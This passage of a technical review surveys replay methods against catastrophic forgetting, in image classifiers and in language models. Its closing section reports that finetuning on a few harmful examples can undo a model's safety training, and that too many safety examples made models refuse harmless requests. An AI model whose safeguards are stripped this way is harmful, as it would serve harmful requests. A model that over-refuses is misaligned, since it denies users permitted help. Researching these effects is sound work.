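| 5 | 62.6% | 54.2% | 73.6% |
| 13 (CUB: 10) | 64.3% | 55.9% | 75.5% |
| Joint training | 68.3% | 62.4% | 65.6% |

Storing one image per class raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points. On CIFAR-100, it also cut forgetting from 27 points to 13. Storing 12 more images per class added only 8.1 points of accuracy.

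Replay beat joint training by ten points on the bird images, so joint training is not an upper limit here. The joint network made only one pass through the data, which was probably too little training, while replay gave the other networks extra training on the stored images. With a reservoir instead of equal space per class, 13 stored images per class were enough to match joint training on CIFAR-100.

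The networks memorised their buffers completely, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had predicted. One experiment examined why this did so little harm. A network was trained on handwritten digits and then on rotated digits, with a buffer of ten images, one per class. Accuracy on the original digits fell from 85% before the second task to 40% after training on the ten stored images alone. Training on both the stored images and the rotated digits gave better results than training on the rotated digits alone, at every angle tested.

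The proposed explanation is that the new data act as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages memorisation. The same weights have to fit thousands of new images as well as the ten old ones, which rules out many ways of fitting only those ten. The new data help when the tasks are related. At the largest rotation, where some digits start to look like others, adding the new task lowered accuracy on the old one to 30%, from 40% with the stored images alone.

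### What overfitting to the buffer costs

Replay can lose accuracy to overfitting even when it is better than no replay. *Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) examined this loss in class-incremental learning, where the network doesn't receive the task identity.

The loss can be pictured as a landscape over all possible weights. Learning the first task takes the network into a region where the loss on that task is low. When the second task begins, the weights first move towards a solution for that task alone. As the loss on the stored images rises, the weights change direction, and training ends near the edge of the first region. The network therefore keeps much of its old ability. But a few stored images mark the edge only roughly, so the loss can be low on those images and already rising on the rest of the old data.

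Measurements on miniImageNet are consistent with this. Averaged over 100 runs, the loss on stored images from the first task was close to zero after the second and fifth tasks, while the loss on test images from that task had risen. The test loss rose steadily along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones, with no ridge between them, so the network had not moved to a separate basin.

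Verwimp and colleagues then tried to move the weights back from the edge by training on only the buffer for up to 20 more updates after each task. The table gives average accuracy after five tasks, for buffers of 100, 500 and 1,000 images in total.

| Dataset and method | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain replay | 72.9% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, extra updates | 82.3% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
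| CIFAR-10, plain replay | 46.7% | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, extra updates | 47.4% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| miniImageNet (25 classes), plain replay | 25.7% | 39.7% | 46.6% |
| miniImageNet (25 classes), extra updates | 29.8% | 42.3% | 47.4% |

The gain is largest for the smallest buffers, as expected if overfitting is the cause, though on CIFAR-10 the difference is within the variation between runs. A simpler explanation for part of the gain may be that updates on the buffer alone counteract a bias towards the newest classes, which arises because half the images in ordinary replay batches were new. Such updates would counteract this bias even if the network had not overfitted.

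Verwimp and colleagues present their results as evidence against the regularisation account, but their objection is limited to dissimilar tasks, which they say pull the weights towards the edge instead of regularising them. The drop from 40% to 30% at the largest rotation is consistent with this. They also found that replay beat sequential training on all three datasets, by 60 points on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on miniImageNet.

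### Accuracy against buffer size when the network must tell all classes apart

Storing one image per class achieves much less in class-incremental learning. Yanowsky and Weinshall tested plain replay and ER-ACE, which stops new samples from pushing down the scores of absent old classes. They used their ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes and no pretraining. The table gives final accuracy over all 100 classes when the stored images are chosen at random within each class.

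| Stored images | Per class | Plain replay | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10.5% | 20.8% |
| 300 | 3 | 14.7% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 5 | 19.9% | 35.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 55.0% | 58.0% |

Plain replay with one image per class accomplished almost nothing, since a network that recognised only the last ten classes, but did so perfectly, would score 10%. The same buffer had added 15.6 points when the network was told which five classes to choose from. One stored image per class apparently helps preserve the features that separate classes within a group, but cannot balance the scores of 90 old classes against those of ten new ones.

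From 500 images upwards, each doubling of the buffer added 9 to 12 points for plain replay and 6 to 7 for ER-ACE. A better loss function can also save a lot of storage. ER-ACE with 1,000 images did slightly better than plain replay with 2,000, though its lead at equal buffer sizes fell from 17 points at 300 images to 3 at 5,000.

Easy datasets need far fewer. *Multi-Scale Structural Features* tested plain replay on a stream of MNIST digits with 100 training images per class. <br>

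*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) reports 88.2% accuracy with 80 digits in the buffer, compared with about 90% for joint training on the same amount of data. With a buffer about a tenth as large, accuracy was 76.0%.

The gain from storing more samples can grow before it shrinks. *CLIFF* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies thin flakes of graphene and similar materials under a microscope. Its final accuracy rose from 41.1% with 20 stored image crops per class to 47.5% with 40, 58.5% with 60 and 63.5% with 100. The largest increase was between 40 and 60 crops, but each figure is an average of only three runs, and larger buffers may also have increased the number of weight updates.

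Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forget Forgetting* that benchmarks commonly allow 20 exemplars per class, about 4% of the training data. They tested much larger buffers on CIFAR-100 and found that the network forgot less but became worse at learning new classes. Resetting the weights before each task restored its ability to learn. In their set-up, a larger buffer also makes up a larger share of the data used in training, so this higher share of replayed samples, rather than the number stored, may be what impairs learning. Varying the buffer size while keeping that share fixed would separate the two effects.

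### GDumb and what it says about the benchmarks

In 2020, Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania proposed a baseline called GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". It fills a class-balanced buffer from the stream and, when the system needs a classifier, trains a network from scratch on that buffer alone.

GDumb trains only on the samples in its buffer, yet it outperformed a wide range of continual learning methods. Those methods had buffers too, and they also trained on every image in the stream. On these benchmarks, then, they either forgot much of what they learned from the stream or learned little from it. A high score could simply reflect a well-balanced buffer and enough training on it.

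Verwimp and colleagues suggest that the result arises because a network that learns tasks in sequence stays in the loss basin of its first task, while the region that suits every task so far shrinks as tasks accumulate. In their account, training from scratch, as GDumb does, can reach a joint solution anywhere. The amount of training also differs, since GDumb can go through its buffer repeatedly, while online learning methods go through the new images once.

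GDumb learns only from stored samples, so its results are not evidence against replay. They are also little evidence about very small buffers, since GDumb does best when memory is large, according to *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024). *Smaller Is Better* (2021) found that shrinking the stored images to 8 by 8 pixels, which makes room for many more of them, improved GDumb's accuracy by 6% to 67% on five datasets. With few images per class, GDumb has almost nothing to learn from, whereas a network that keeps its weights can still draw on all the data it has trained on.

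GDumb retrains for every new task instead of adapting, and *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) argues that this disqualifies it as a continual learning strategy. GDumb is still a useful control, because if a method cannot beat a fresh network trained on the same buffer, its accuracy does not justify keeping the old weights. *FETCH* (2024) describes a compromise that keeps a fixed, pretrained encoder and retrains only the classification layers on the buffer.

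### The stability gap

All the accuracies so far come from tests run after training on a task had finished. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every weight update and introduced the term "stability gap" for the temporary drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, described above, that occurs when a new task begins.

To measure how far accuracy on old tasks falls during later training, De Lange and colleagues averaged the lowest accuracy each task reached after the network had learned it. They divided miniImageNet into 20 tasks and used a buffer of 10,000 images, a fifth of the training data. The final average accuracy was 32.9% with replay and 3.3% without it. The average minimum with replay was 0.5%, so the network still lost nearly all its accuracy on the old tasks at some point during training.

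Infrequent testing hides the drop in accuracy. On MNIST, the average minimum accuracy was 91.3% with tests every 100 updates, 77.4% with tests every ten and 73.0% with tests after every update.

Replay produces hardly any gradient until the network has begun to forget, so some of what looks like retention is relearning. GEM had a larger gap than plain replay on MNIST, although its constraints should prevent the loss on old tasks from rising.

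A larger buffer helps accuracy on old tasks recover after a task change more than it reduces the initial drop. De Lange and colleagues compared buffers of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 digits with one that kept every digit. Accuracy dropped temporarily in all four cases, and it recovered less with smaller buffers. Keeping every digit made the drop somewhat smaller, perhaps because the network could not fit them all perfectly and so still had some gradient from them when the task changed. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) adds that with a very small buffer, the lasting loss of accuracy can exceed the temporary one.

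Making tasks less similar widens the gap far more than it lowers final accuracy. De Lange and colleagues trained networks on three versions of MNIST, each rotated further than the last, and stored 1,000 digits for replay. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80°, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. The gap can also appear when the type of data stays the same. *Chunking* (2023) reports sudden drops in accuracy when a network receives data from a single distribution in ten successive portions.

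Changing how training begins can reduce the temporary drop, or stability gap, without a larger buffer. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually changes each sample's weight from the one used for new data to the one used for replayed data, which substantially reduced the gap. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) combines replay with measures including softer training targets, better starting weights for new classes and LoRA. LoRA reduced the gap more than any other single component, but LoRA alone left a gap three times as large as the full combination did.

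### How far pretraining reduces the need

A pretrained network already has useful features when the first task begins, so replay has less forgetting to prevent. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, the bird classifier started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the other networks started from random weights. The bird classifier forgot 3 points with one stored image per class, and the CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet networks forgot 6 points with 13 images per class. The datasets also differ, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

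The clearest measurement comes from robotics. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares large pretrained models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, with smaller models trained from scratch. With a buffer of 2% of the data, or 100 samples per task, the pretrained models scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on a measure of forgetting, while the smaller models scored 0.4 to 0.5. The smaller models needed more than 20% of the data to match the pretrained ones. The pretrained models therefore needed at least ten times less stored data, but they were also larger, and size alone may reduce forgetting.

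*Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (2026) describes a system in which several clients each keep a buffer of image features from CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 53.1% with 100 samples per client, 57.5% with 500 and 57.8% with 2,000. It levels off early because the features are fixed and the samples only have to define the classifier on top of them. The total number of samples depends on the number of clients, so these buffer sizes are not comparable with those of a single network.

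None of these studies trains the same image classifier with and without pretraining over a range of buffer sizes, so the tenfold reduction is only a reasonable guess for classifiers.

### Gains per added exemplar

The table uses the results above to give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each exemplar added per class. Adding one exemplar per class means storing 100 more images on CIFAR-100 and ten more on CIFAR-10.

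| Source | Dataset and setting | Small buffer | Larger buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* | CIFAR-100, task given, one pass | 0 to 1: 15.6 | 5 to 13: 0.21 |
| *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* | CUB, task given, one pass, pretrained | 0 to 1: 9.3 | 5 to 10: 0.38 |
| Yanowsky and Weinshall | CIFAR-100, all classes, plain replay | 1 to 3: 2.1 | 40 to 50: 0.38 |
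| Yanowsky and Weinshall | CIFAR-100, all classes, ER-ACE | 1 to 3: 5.5 | 40 to 50: 0.26 |
| Verwimp and colleagues | MNIST, all classes | 10 to 50: 0.36 | 50 to 100: 0.06 |
| Verwimp and colleagues | CIFAR-10, all classes | 10 to 50: 0.46 | 50 to 100: 0.11 |
| Verwimp and colleagues | miniImageNet, 25 classes | 4 to 20: 0.88 | 20 to 40: 0.35 |
| *CLIFF* | Material flakes | 20 to 40: 0.32 | 60 to 100: 0.12 |

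Classifiers need more stored samples when there are more classes. The buffer has to grow to keep the same number of images per class, and the classifier has to distinguish each image from more alternatives. In the single-pass comparison by Shanbhag and colleagues, plain replay with 20 images per class reached 32.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 20.8% on CIFAR-100, even though the CIFAR-100 buffer was ten times as large. Some of this difference would remain under joint training, because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten.

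A buffer of a given size also gives lower accuracy when the network makes only one pass over the data. With the same 2,000 stored CIFAR-100 images, plain replay reached 40.5% when Yanowsky and Weinshall made 100 passes through each group, about twice the single-pass figure, though the two experiments differ in other details too. Storing more images can only partly make up for too few passes, because joint training on all the data also does worse with too few.

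The evidence on dissimilar tasks is less consistent. On the rotated digits, accuracy at a fixed buffer size falls as tasks become less alike. *Neural Succession* (2026) measured the buffer size that each of 20 task changes required, trying sizes from 0 to 1,000 examples in steps of 25. All 20 met a 10% forgetting criterion with at most 325 examples, and the median requirement was 100. The first 25 examples reduced forgetting most when the tasks were incompatible, partly because there was more forgetting to remove. But the buffer size needed to meet the criterion did not follow the order of compatibility, so task similarity was a poor guide to how many examples to store.

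## How much old text language models need

Storing old text costs little, so the main question for language models is what share of training should go to it. Recommendations range from 1% to 50%, largely because the studies vary in training length and in how much the new text differs from the old.

### The first replay fractions

In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (2022), Thomas Scialom, Tuhin Chakrabarty and Smaranda Muresan taught a language model eight new tasks one after another, including simplifying text and writing haiku. The model, T0, had already learned to follow instructions for dozens of other tasks. When they kept 1% of the examples from each earlier task in the training data, the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions both learned the new tasks and lost very little performance on the old ones.

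That 1% is a share of each old dataset, and the replay fraction can be much higher. Suppose a model has learned 50 tasks and is now learning another, and all the datasets are the same size. Keeping 1% of each old dataset then adds half as many old examples as new ones, so a third of the training data is old.

Adam Ibrahim, Benjamin Thérien and colleagues (2024) studied much longer runs in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then continued with either 300 billion tokens from another English collection, a weak shift, or 200 billion tokens of German, a strong one. They settled on 5% replay for the weak shift and 25% for the strong one. At the start of the new stage they raised the learning rate again, then lowered it gradually. The results came close to those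 of a model trained from scratch on both datasets together. The same was true of a 10-billion-parameter model on the weak shift with 5% replay.

### A formula for short finetuning runs

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how forgetting depends on the replay fraction, model size and amount of new text. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text. They finetuned each on 12 specialised domains, using between 0.3 and 30 million tokens of new text and replay fractions of 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs.

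With so little new text, a model soon starts to memorise it, and its loss on held-out text from the same domain falls and then rises. Bethune and colleagues evaluated every run at the lowest point of that curve. For each domain, they fitted the loss on pretraining text at that point with

L_pt = L⁰_pt + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

where L⁰_pt is the same loss before finetuning, D the number of distinct new tokens, N the number of parameters and p the replay fraction. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that differ between domains.

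Forgetting grows with dataset size D because a model takes more steps to reach its lowest loss on a larger dataset, and its weights move further. It shrinks with model size N, presumably because a larger model has more spare capacity. A replay fraction of p has the same effect on the formula's middle term as multiplying N by 1 + B·p. For scientific papers from Arxiv, B is 544, so 1% replay is equivalent to making the model 6.4 times as large in that term.

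The replay factor (1 + B·p)^(−α) gives the share of the middle term that remains:

| Domain | A | B | α | β | E | Share left at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv | 1,523 | 544 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 6.44^(−0.74) = 25% |
| DM Mathematics (school-style problems) | 389 | 9,135 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 92.35^(−0.74) = 4% |
| Free Law (court opinions) | 596 | 263 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 3.63^(−0.78) = 37% |

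Replay helps most with the mathematics problems, which differ greatly from web text and cause the most forgetting. For English Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, 49% of the forgetting term remains with replay.

The next table shows the total rise in pretraining loss that the constants predict for 30 million new tokens, the largest amount tested. The published constants are rounded, so the larger entries could be off by a tenth or more.

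| Domain | 41M parameters, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B, no replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DM Mathematics | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Free Law | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.68 in loss halves the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token, and a rise of 0.22 lowers it by a fifth. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay prevents forgetting. This is more accurate for the largest model than for the smallest, which still forgets noticeably on Arxiv and Free Law.

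In the largest model, nearly all the remaining rise comes from E, which replay does not affect. Bethune and colleagues trace this constant to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, which lets the weights settle and lowers the loss. Finetuning then uses a higher rate, a thirtieth of the pretraining peak, and undoes part of that reduction. If they are right, the loss would rise even if all the finetuning data were pretraining text. Their explanation also fits E being almost the same in all 12 domains, between 0.05 and 0.06.

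The formula's average error is 0.49% of the whole loss, or about 0.015 on a loss of 3. That is roughly a fifth of the smallest rises in the table, so the formula is more reliable for telling severe forgetting from mild than for ranking cases of mild forgetting. It extrapolates fairly well, since it predicted the pretraining loss of the larger runs with an error of 0.83% when fitted only on models up to 334 million parameters and datasets up to 3 million tokens.

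Replay used very little old text in these experiments. One typical run reached its lowest point after about 1,800 steps of 32 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, so 1% replay was about 600,000 tokens. The smallest model needed even less when the new dataset was small. When the new dataset was large and the pool of old text was small, the model saw the pool so many times that it overfitted to it and forgot more of the old text outside it.

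### Why 1% is too little for long runs

Continual pretraining can change the weights far more than these finetuning runs can. Pretraining on 100 billion tokens uses over 3,000 times as much new text as the largest of the runs, and it often returns to a high learning rate. It also seldom repeats text, so training doesn't have to stop because of an early rise in the held-out loss.

At a replay fraction of 1%, the weight λ of the old loss is 1/99. In the one-weight example from the introduction, where the old and new tasks conflict, the combined loss then has its minimum at w = 0.99, almost exactly where the new task alone would put it. A little replay can still help a lot in a short run, which may end long before the weights reach that minimum, but it helps less in a long run, which has time to reach it.

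The formula of Bethune and colleagues also implies that training on more tokens requires a larger share of replay. Going from 30 million to 100 billion tokens multiplies D^β for Arxiv by about 11. To keep the middle term at the level that 1% replay achieved with 30 million tokens, p would have to rise to about 32%. That figure is far outside the range they tested, and its closeness to the 25% that Ibrahim and colleagues used for German may be a coincidence.

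Direct measurements at an intermediate scale also show that 1% would be low. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model, on legal text and separately on German. Each run covered about 12.4 billion tokens, old and new combined. The model's developer, NVIDIA, has released much of its pretraining data, so the researchers could replay the original text. The table shows the loss on held-out new text, the rise in loss on old text, and the average drop in accuracy over four groups of tests, such as reasoning and general knowledge.

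| New text | Replay fraction | Loss on new text | Rise in old loss | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| German | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| German | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| German | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| German | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |

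In the run on legal documents, making 10% of the training tokens old text removed more than three quarters of the rise in loss on old text, and the model learned the new text just as well. Raising the share from 20% to 50% removed most of the remaining rise, but the model learned less of the new text because legal documents then made up only half of the fixed number of training tokens.

Accuracy recovered much less than the loss did. With 10% replay, the legal model's accuracy still fell by more than half as much as it did without replay. The two measures can also rank methods differently. Thede and colleagues tried averaging the weights of the original model with those of the legal model trained without replay. An average with 60% of the weight on the legal model raised the loss on old text by 0.256, over ten times the rise with 50% replay, but its accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, compared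 with 3.6 for 50% replay. The rise in pretraining loss is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a model has kept its abilities.

### Replay or a larger model

Both replay and a larger model reduce forgetting, and both take more computing. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* compares the two in models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on English, French and German in turn. In its set-up, 25% replay raises the computing per new token by a third, and 50% replay doubles it. The table gives the average loss over the three languages at the end of training.

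| Parameters | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.65 |
| 560 million | 2.90 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| 6 billion | 1.47 | 1.08 | 0.97 |

The model with 560 million parameters and 25% replay did better than the one with a billion parameters and no replay, although it needed less computing to train and would need less to run. Curves fitted to all four model sizes suggest that extra computing helps more when used for 25% replay than for a larger model, but that using it to raise replay from 25% to 50% helps less than using it for a larger model.

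These losses do not isolate forgetting, however. The models already differed before French began. After the English stage, the 6-billion-parameter model had an English loss of 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with 25% replay, even though there was no earlier language to replay. Subtracting the loss at that point from the final English loss gives a cleaner measure:

| Parameters | Rise in English loss, no replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
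|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 560 million | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 6 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

By this measure, replay clearly reduced forgetting in the three smaller models but barely reduced it in the largest, which forgot little anyway. The largest model's better final loss came almost entirely from the unexplained difference after the first stage. Because the fitted curves include this difference, the comparison of computing budgets is weaker.

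The same problem affects the results for gradient alignment, the idea behind Meta-Experience Replay. After every 500 batches, the program moved the weights back to a point a tenth of the way from their earlier values to their current ones. Combined with replay, this gave an equal or lower final English loss in all eight comparisons. But the loss rose less after the English stage in only two of them, so much of the benefit again seems to come from learning English better initially.

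Results on HellaSwag, a test of English reading and common sense, give some independent support for moderate replay. The largest model scored 55.3% after sequential training, 66.7% with 25% replay, 66.9% with 50% replay and 67.8% after joint training. Replaying 25% old text closed about nine tenths of the gap between sequential and joint training, and doubling that share added only 0.2 points.

### Choosing old text by how much the model has forgotten

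With a fixed fraction, the model trains on as much old text at the start, when it has forgotten nothing, as it does later. This approach also treats all old text alike, though the model forgets some kinds more than others. Thede and colleagues propose Replay on Demand (RoD), which chooses each batch from old and new texts together, without reserving a fixed share for either.

The program draws twice as many texts as it can train on, half of them old and half new, and gives each text x a score:

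ρ(x) = ℓ(x; θ_t) − ℓ(x; θ_new) for a new text

ρ(x) = ℓ(x; θ_t) − ℓ(x; θ_0) for an old text

ℓ is the average loss per token, θ_t the current weights, and θ_0 the weights before the new training. θ_new is the weights of a separate model, trained on the new data alone until it stopped improving. The score estimates how much the model can still learn from a new text and measures how much it has forgotten of an old one. The program trains on the highest-scoring half of the texts, whatever mixture of old and new that produces.

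Subtracting a reference loss keeps the program from choosing text just because it is hard to predict. A page of random serial numbers, for example, has a high loss under every model, so its score stays near zero. At the start of training, θ_t equals θ_0, so every old text scores exactly zero and the batches are almost entirely new text. As the model learns the new data and starts to forget the old, the scores of new texts fall and those of old texts rise. In the experiments, replayed text reached 19% to 32% of the batch towards the end of training.

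On the legal data, RoD reached the same loss on new text as 10% fixed replay, 0.967, and cut the rise in old loss by 43%, from 0.125 to 0.071. The drop in accuracy shrank from 6.7 to 4.9 points. The scoring rule's own advantage is smaller, because RoD also replayed more often, 21% of the time on average. Fixed replay at 20% left a rise of 0.082 and a loss of 0.970 on new text, so doubling the fraction could account for about four fifths of the reduction in old loss. Compared with 20% replay, RoD cut the rise by a further 13% and learned the new text slightly better, without a search for the right fraction. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference of this size might not hold up.

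An experiment that kept the average replay fraction constant provides stronger evidence for the scoring rule. Ranking only the old texts by score gave about the same results as choosing them at random. Ranking the new texts separately as well improved learning, and ranking both groups together improved it further and substantially reduced forgetting.

As intended, RoD also favored the kinds of text that the model forgot most without replay. In the German run, these appeared in replay at up to 2.1 times their share of the pool. Fixed replay reduced forgetting for all kinds of text, but the most vulnerable kinds were still forgotten most. With RoD, forgetting differed much less between kinds of text.

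RoD works less well when the original pretraining data are unavailable. Alibaba has not published the data behind Qwen3.5, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data as a proxy. When they trained the 9-billion-parameter model on German, its loss on the replayed text rose less with RoD than with 17% fixed replay (0.028 against 0.035), but its accuracy fell more (6.1 points against 5.2). Most of the extra drop in accuracy was in reasoning and mathematics.

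One likely cause is that a model can lower its loss on unfamiliar replay text by learning that text's patterns, which hides some of what the model has forgotten. The KL loss that Marek and colleagues used with substitute text avoids this problem. Thede and colleagues suggested a score of this type but did not test one.

RoD needs extra computing to train the reference model and score the candidates, but a smaller model can do this work. When a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters chose the batches and one with 35 billion trained on them in the same order, the larger model's loss on old text rose by 0.024. It rose by 0.027 with replay fixed at 32%, and by 0.483 without replay.

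### Reviewing texts at growing intervals

People who learn vocabulary with flashcards often see easy cards at growing intervals and difficult ones again almost at once. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, applied SuperMemo-2, a scheduling algorithm for flashcards, to the texts in continual pretraining. Each text, old or new, has an interval I and an "ease" E that starts at 2.5. When the model trains on a text, the program converts its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, into a grade q from 0 (forgotten) to 5 (well remembered). It then updates the ease:

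E ← max( 1.3, E + 0.1 − (5 − q) · (0.08 + 0.02 · (5 − q)) )

If the grade q is below 3, the text comes back at the next step. Otherwise, the interval is 1 step after the first success, 6 after the second, and the previous interval I times the ease E, rounded up, after each later one. A text that always earns a 4 keeps its ease of 2.5, so its successive intervals are 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 steps. If it then earns a 2, the interval drops back to 1.

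Atreya and colleagues updated two models with recent changes to Wikipedia and, separately, with recent program code. Up to 20% of each batch was old text. They compared their scheduling method with uniform replay at the same fraction, testing the models on questions about the old and new material. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on old Wikipedia questions was 50.2% before the update, 43.0% after training without replay, 46.2% with uniform replay and 51.6% with scheduling. For the smaller TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, the figures in the same order were 54.3%, 11.7%, 25.2% and 49.0%.

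The TinyLlama results look unreliable. If the questions have four options, as in the MMLU test they imitate, guessing would score 25%, so a score of 11.7% suggests that the model often failed to produce a usable answer. With scheduling, accuracy on old questions also fell from 49.6% at a replay fraction of 20% to 23.4% at 35% and 21.8% at 50%. More old text should not halve accuracy on old material, so either single runs vary a lot or the method works only near the settings chosen for it. Scheduling's 5.4-point advantage over uniform replay on the larger model is more believable.

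On general tests, uniform replay did worse than no replay:

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 57.5% | 53.9% | 77.6% |
| No replay | 51.4% | 44.3% | 38.8% |
| Uniform replay | 50.0% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| Scheduled replay | 57.8% | 52.6% | 76.7% |

Atreya and colleagues warn that poorly scheduled replay can damage reasoning, but they have not confirmed a mechanism. Each row comes from one training run. Scores barely differed between uniform replay and no replay on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option, but collapsed on BBH and GSM8K, where it usually has to write out an answer. A model that no longer gave answers in the expected form would produce the same pattern. The replayed articles and code were also a poor substitute for the instructions and worked problems that had taught the model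 the abilities these tests measure.

Scheduling and RoD both aim to replay what the model is forgetting. SuperMemo-2 grades a text only by its perplexity, with fixed thresholds, so it can't distinguish texts the model has forgotten from texts it never predicted well. Texts the model never predicted well can therefore return at every step without any benefit. RoD separates the two by subtracting the original model's loss. A natural next experiment would be to combine such a score with growing intervals.

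### When old text improves the new task

Replay normally reduces performance on the new data somewhat. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can improve that performance when new data are scarce. They trained models with 150 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens in total, of which 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain. The rest was general web text. The target domains were mathematics (FineMath), program code (StarCoder) and instructions with answers (Flan).

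They measured the benefit as data efficiency. An efficiency of 1.5 means that training without replay would need 1.5 times as much target data to reach the same loss. They tested replay in ordinary finetuning, which restarts the learning rate schedule, and in mid-training, where the target data come at the end of a single schedule while the learning rate falls. In both cases, they shortened the earlier stage to keep the total number of steps the same when they added replayed text. For mid-training, they also searched for the best split of the target data between the two stages.

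| Target domain | Finetuning with replay | Mid-training with replay | Mid-training with replay and some target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The mid-training figures are relative to mid-training without replay, which was already several times as efficient as ordinary finetuning, so readers cannot tell which procedure is best overall by comparing the columns.

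Kotha and Liang offer two explanations. Switching abruptly to new data makes the first few steps of finetuning unstable, and replay makes the switch slightly less abrupt. More importantly, a model trained many times on the same small dataset fits its accidental features, and including old text in the same batches limits this. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* showed the same effect in reverse in its experiment with ten stored digits, where plentiful new images kept the network from overfitting a few old ones. Bethune and colleagues also found that a little replay sometimes lowered the best loss on new text, especially for small models. When the new text was 900,000 tokens of company emails, that loss first fell as replay increased, then rose.

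Too much old text crowds out the target data, and the limit is lower for domains that are less like the web text. It was lowest for program code, which the makers of the web collection had filtered out. Replay also helps less if the model has already seen the target domain. When three quarters of the code was in the first training stage, replay in the second no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

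Two tests with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models suggest the effect is useful in practice. Replaying general instruction data while training a model to navigate websites improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%. Replaying general web text alongside 200 million tokens of Basque improved accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. Both tests used proxy replay. Kotha and Liang evaluated only the target tasks, so they did not measure how much the models forgot.

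### Replaying safety examples

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later finetuning can weaken this behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting and compares several remedies from continual learning, including replay, penalties on weight changes and model merging. The tests used models from three families, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, finetuned on mathematics, code or sentiment classification. In some runs, the new data also contained harmful examples. Harmful requests succeeded less often with every remedy than with ordinary finetuning. Dark Experience Replay worked best and kept performance on the new task.

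Earlier studies had found that ordinary replay of safety examples helped but was not a complete remedy. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that finetuning on as few as ten harmful examples could undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that harmless data could weaken it too. Mixing in safety examples reduced the damage, but the models remained less safe than before finetuning. The same year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported that adding a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the finetuning data, made Llama models much safer. Adding too many led the models to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

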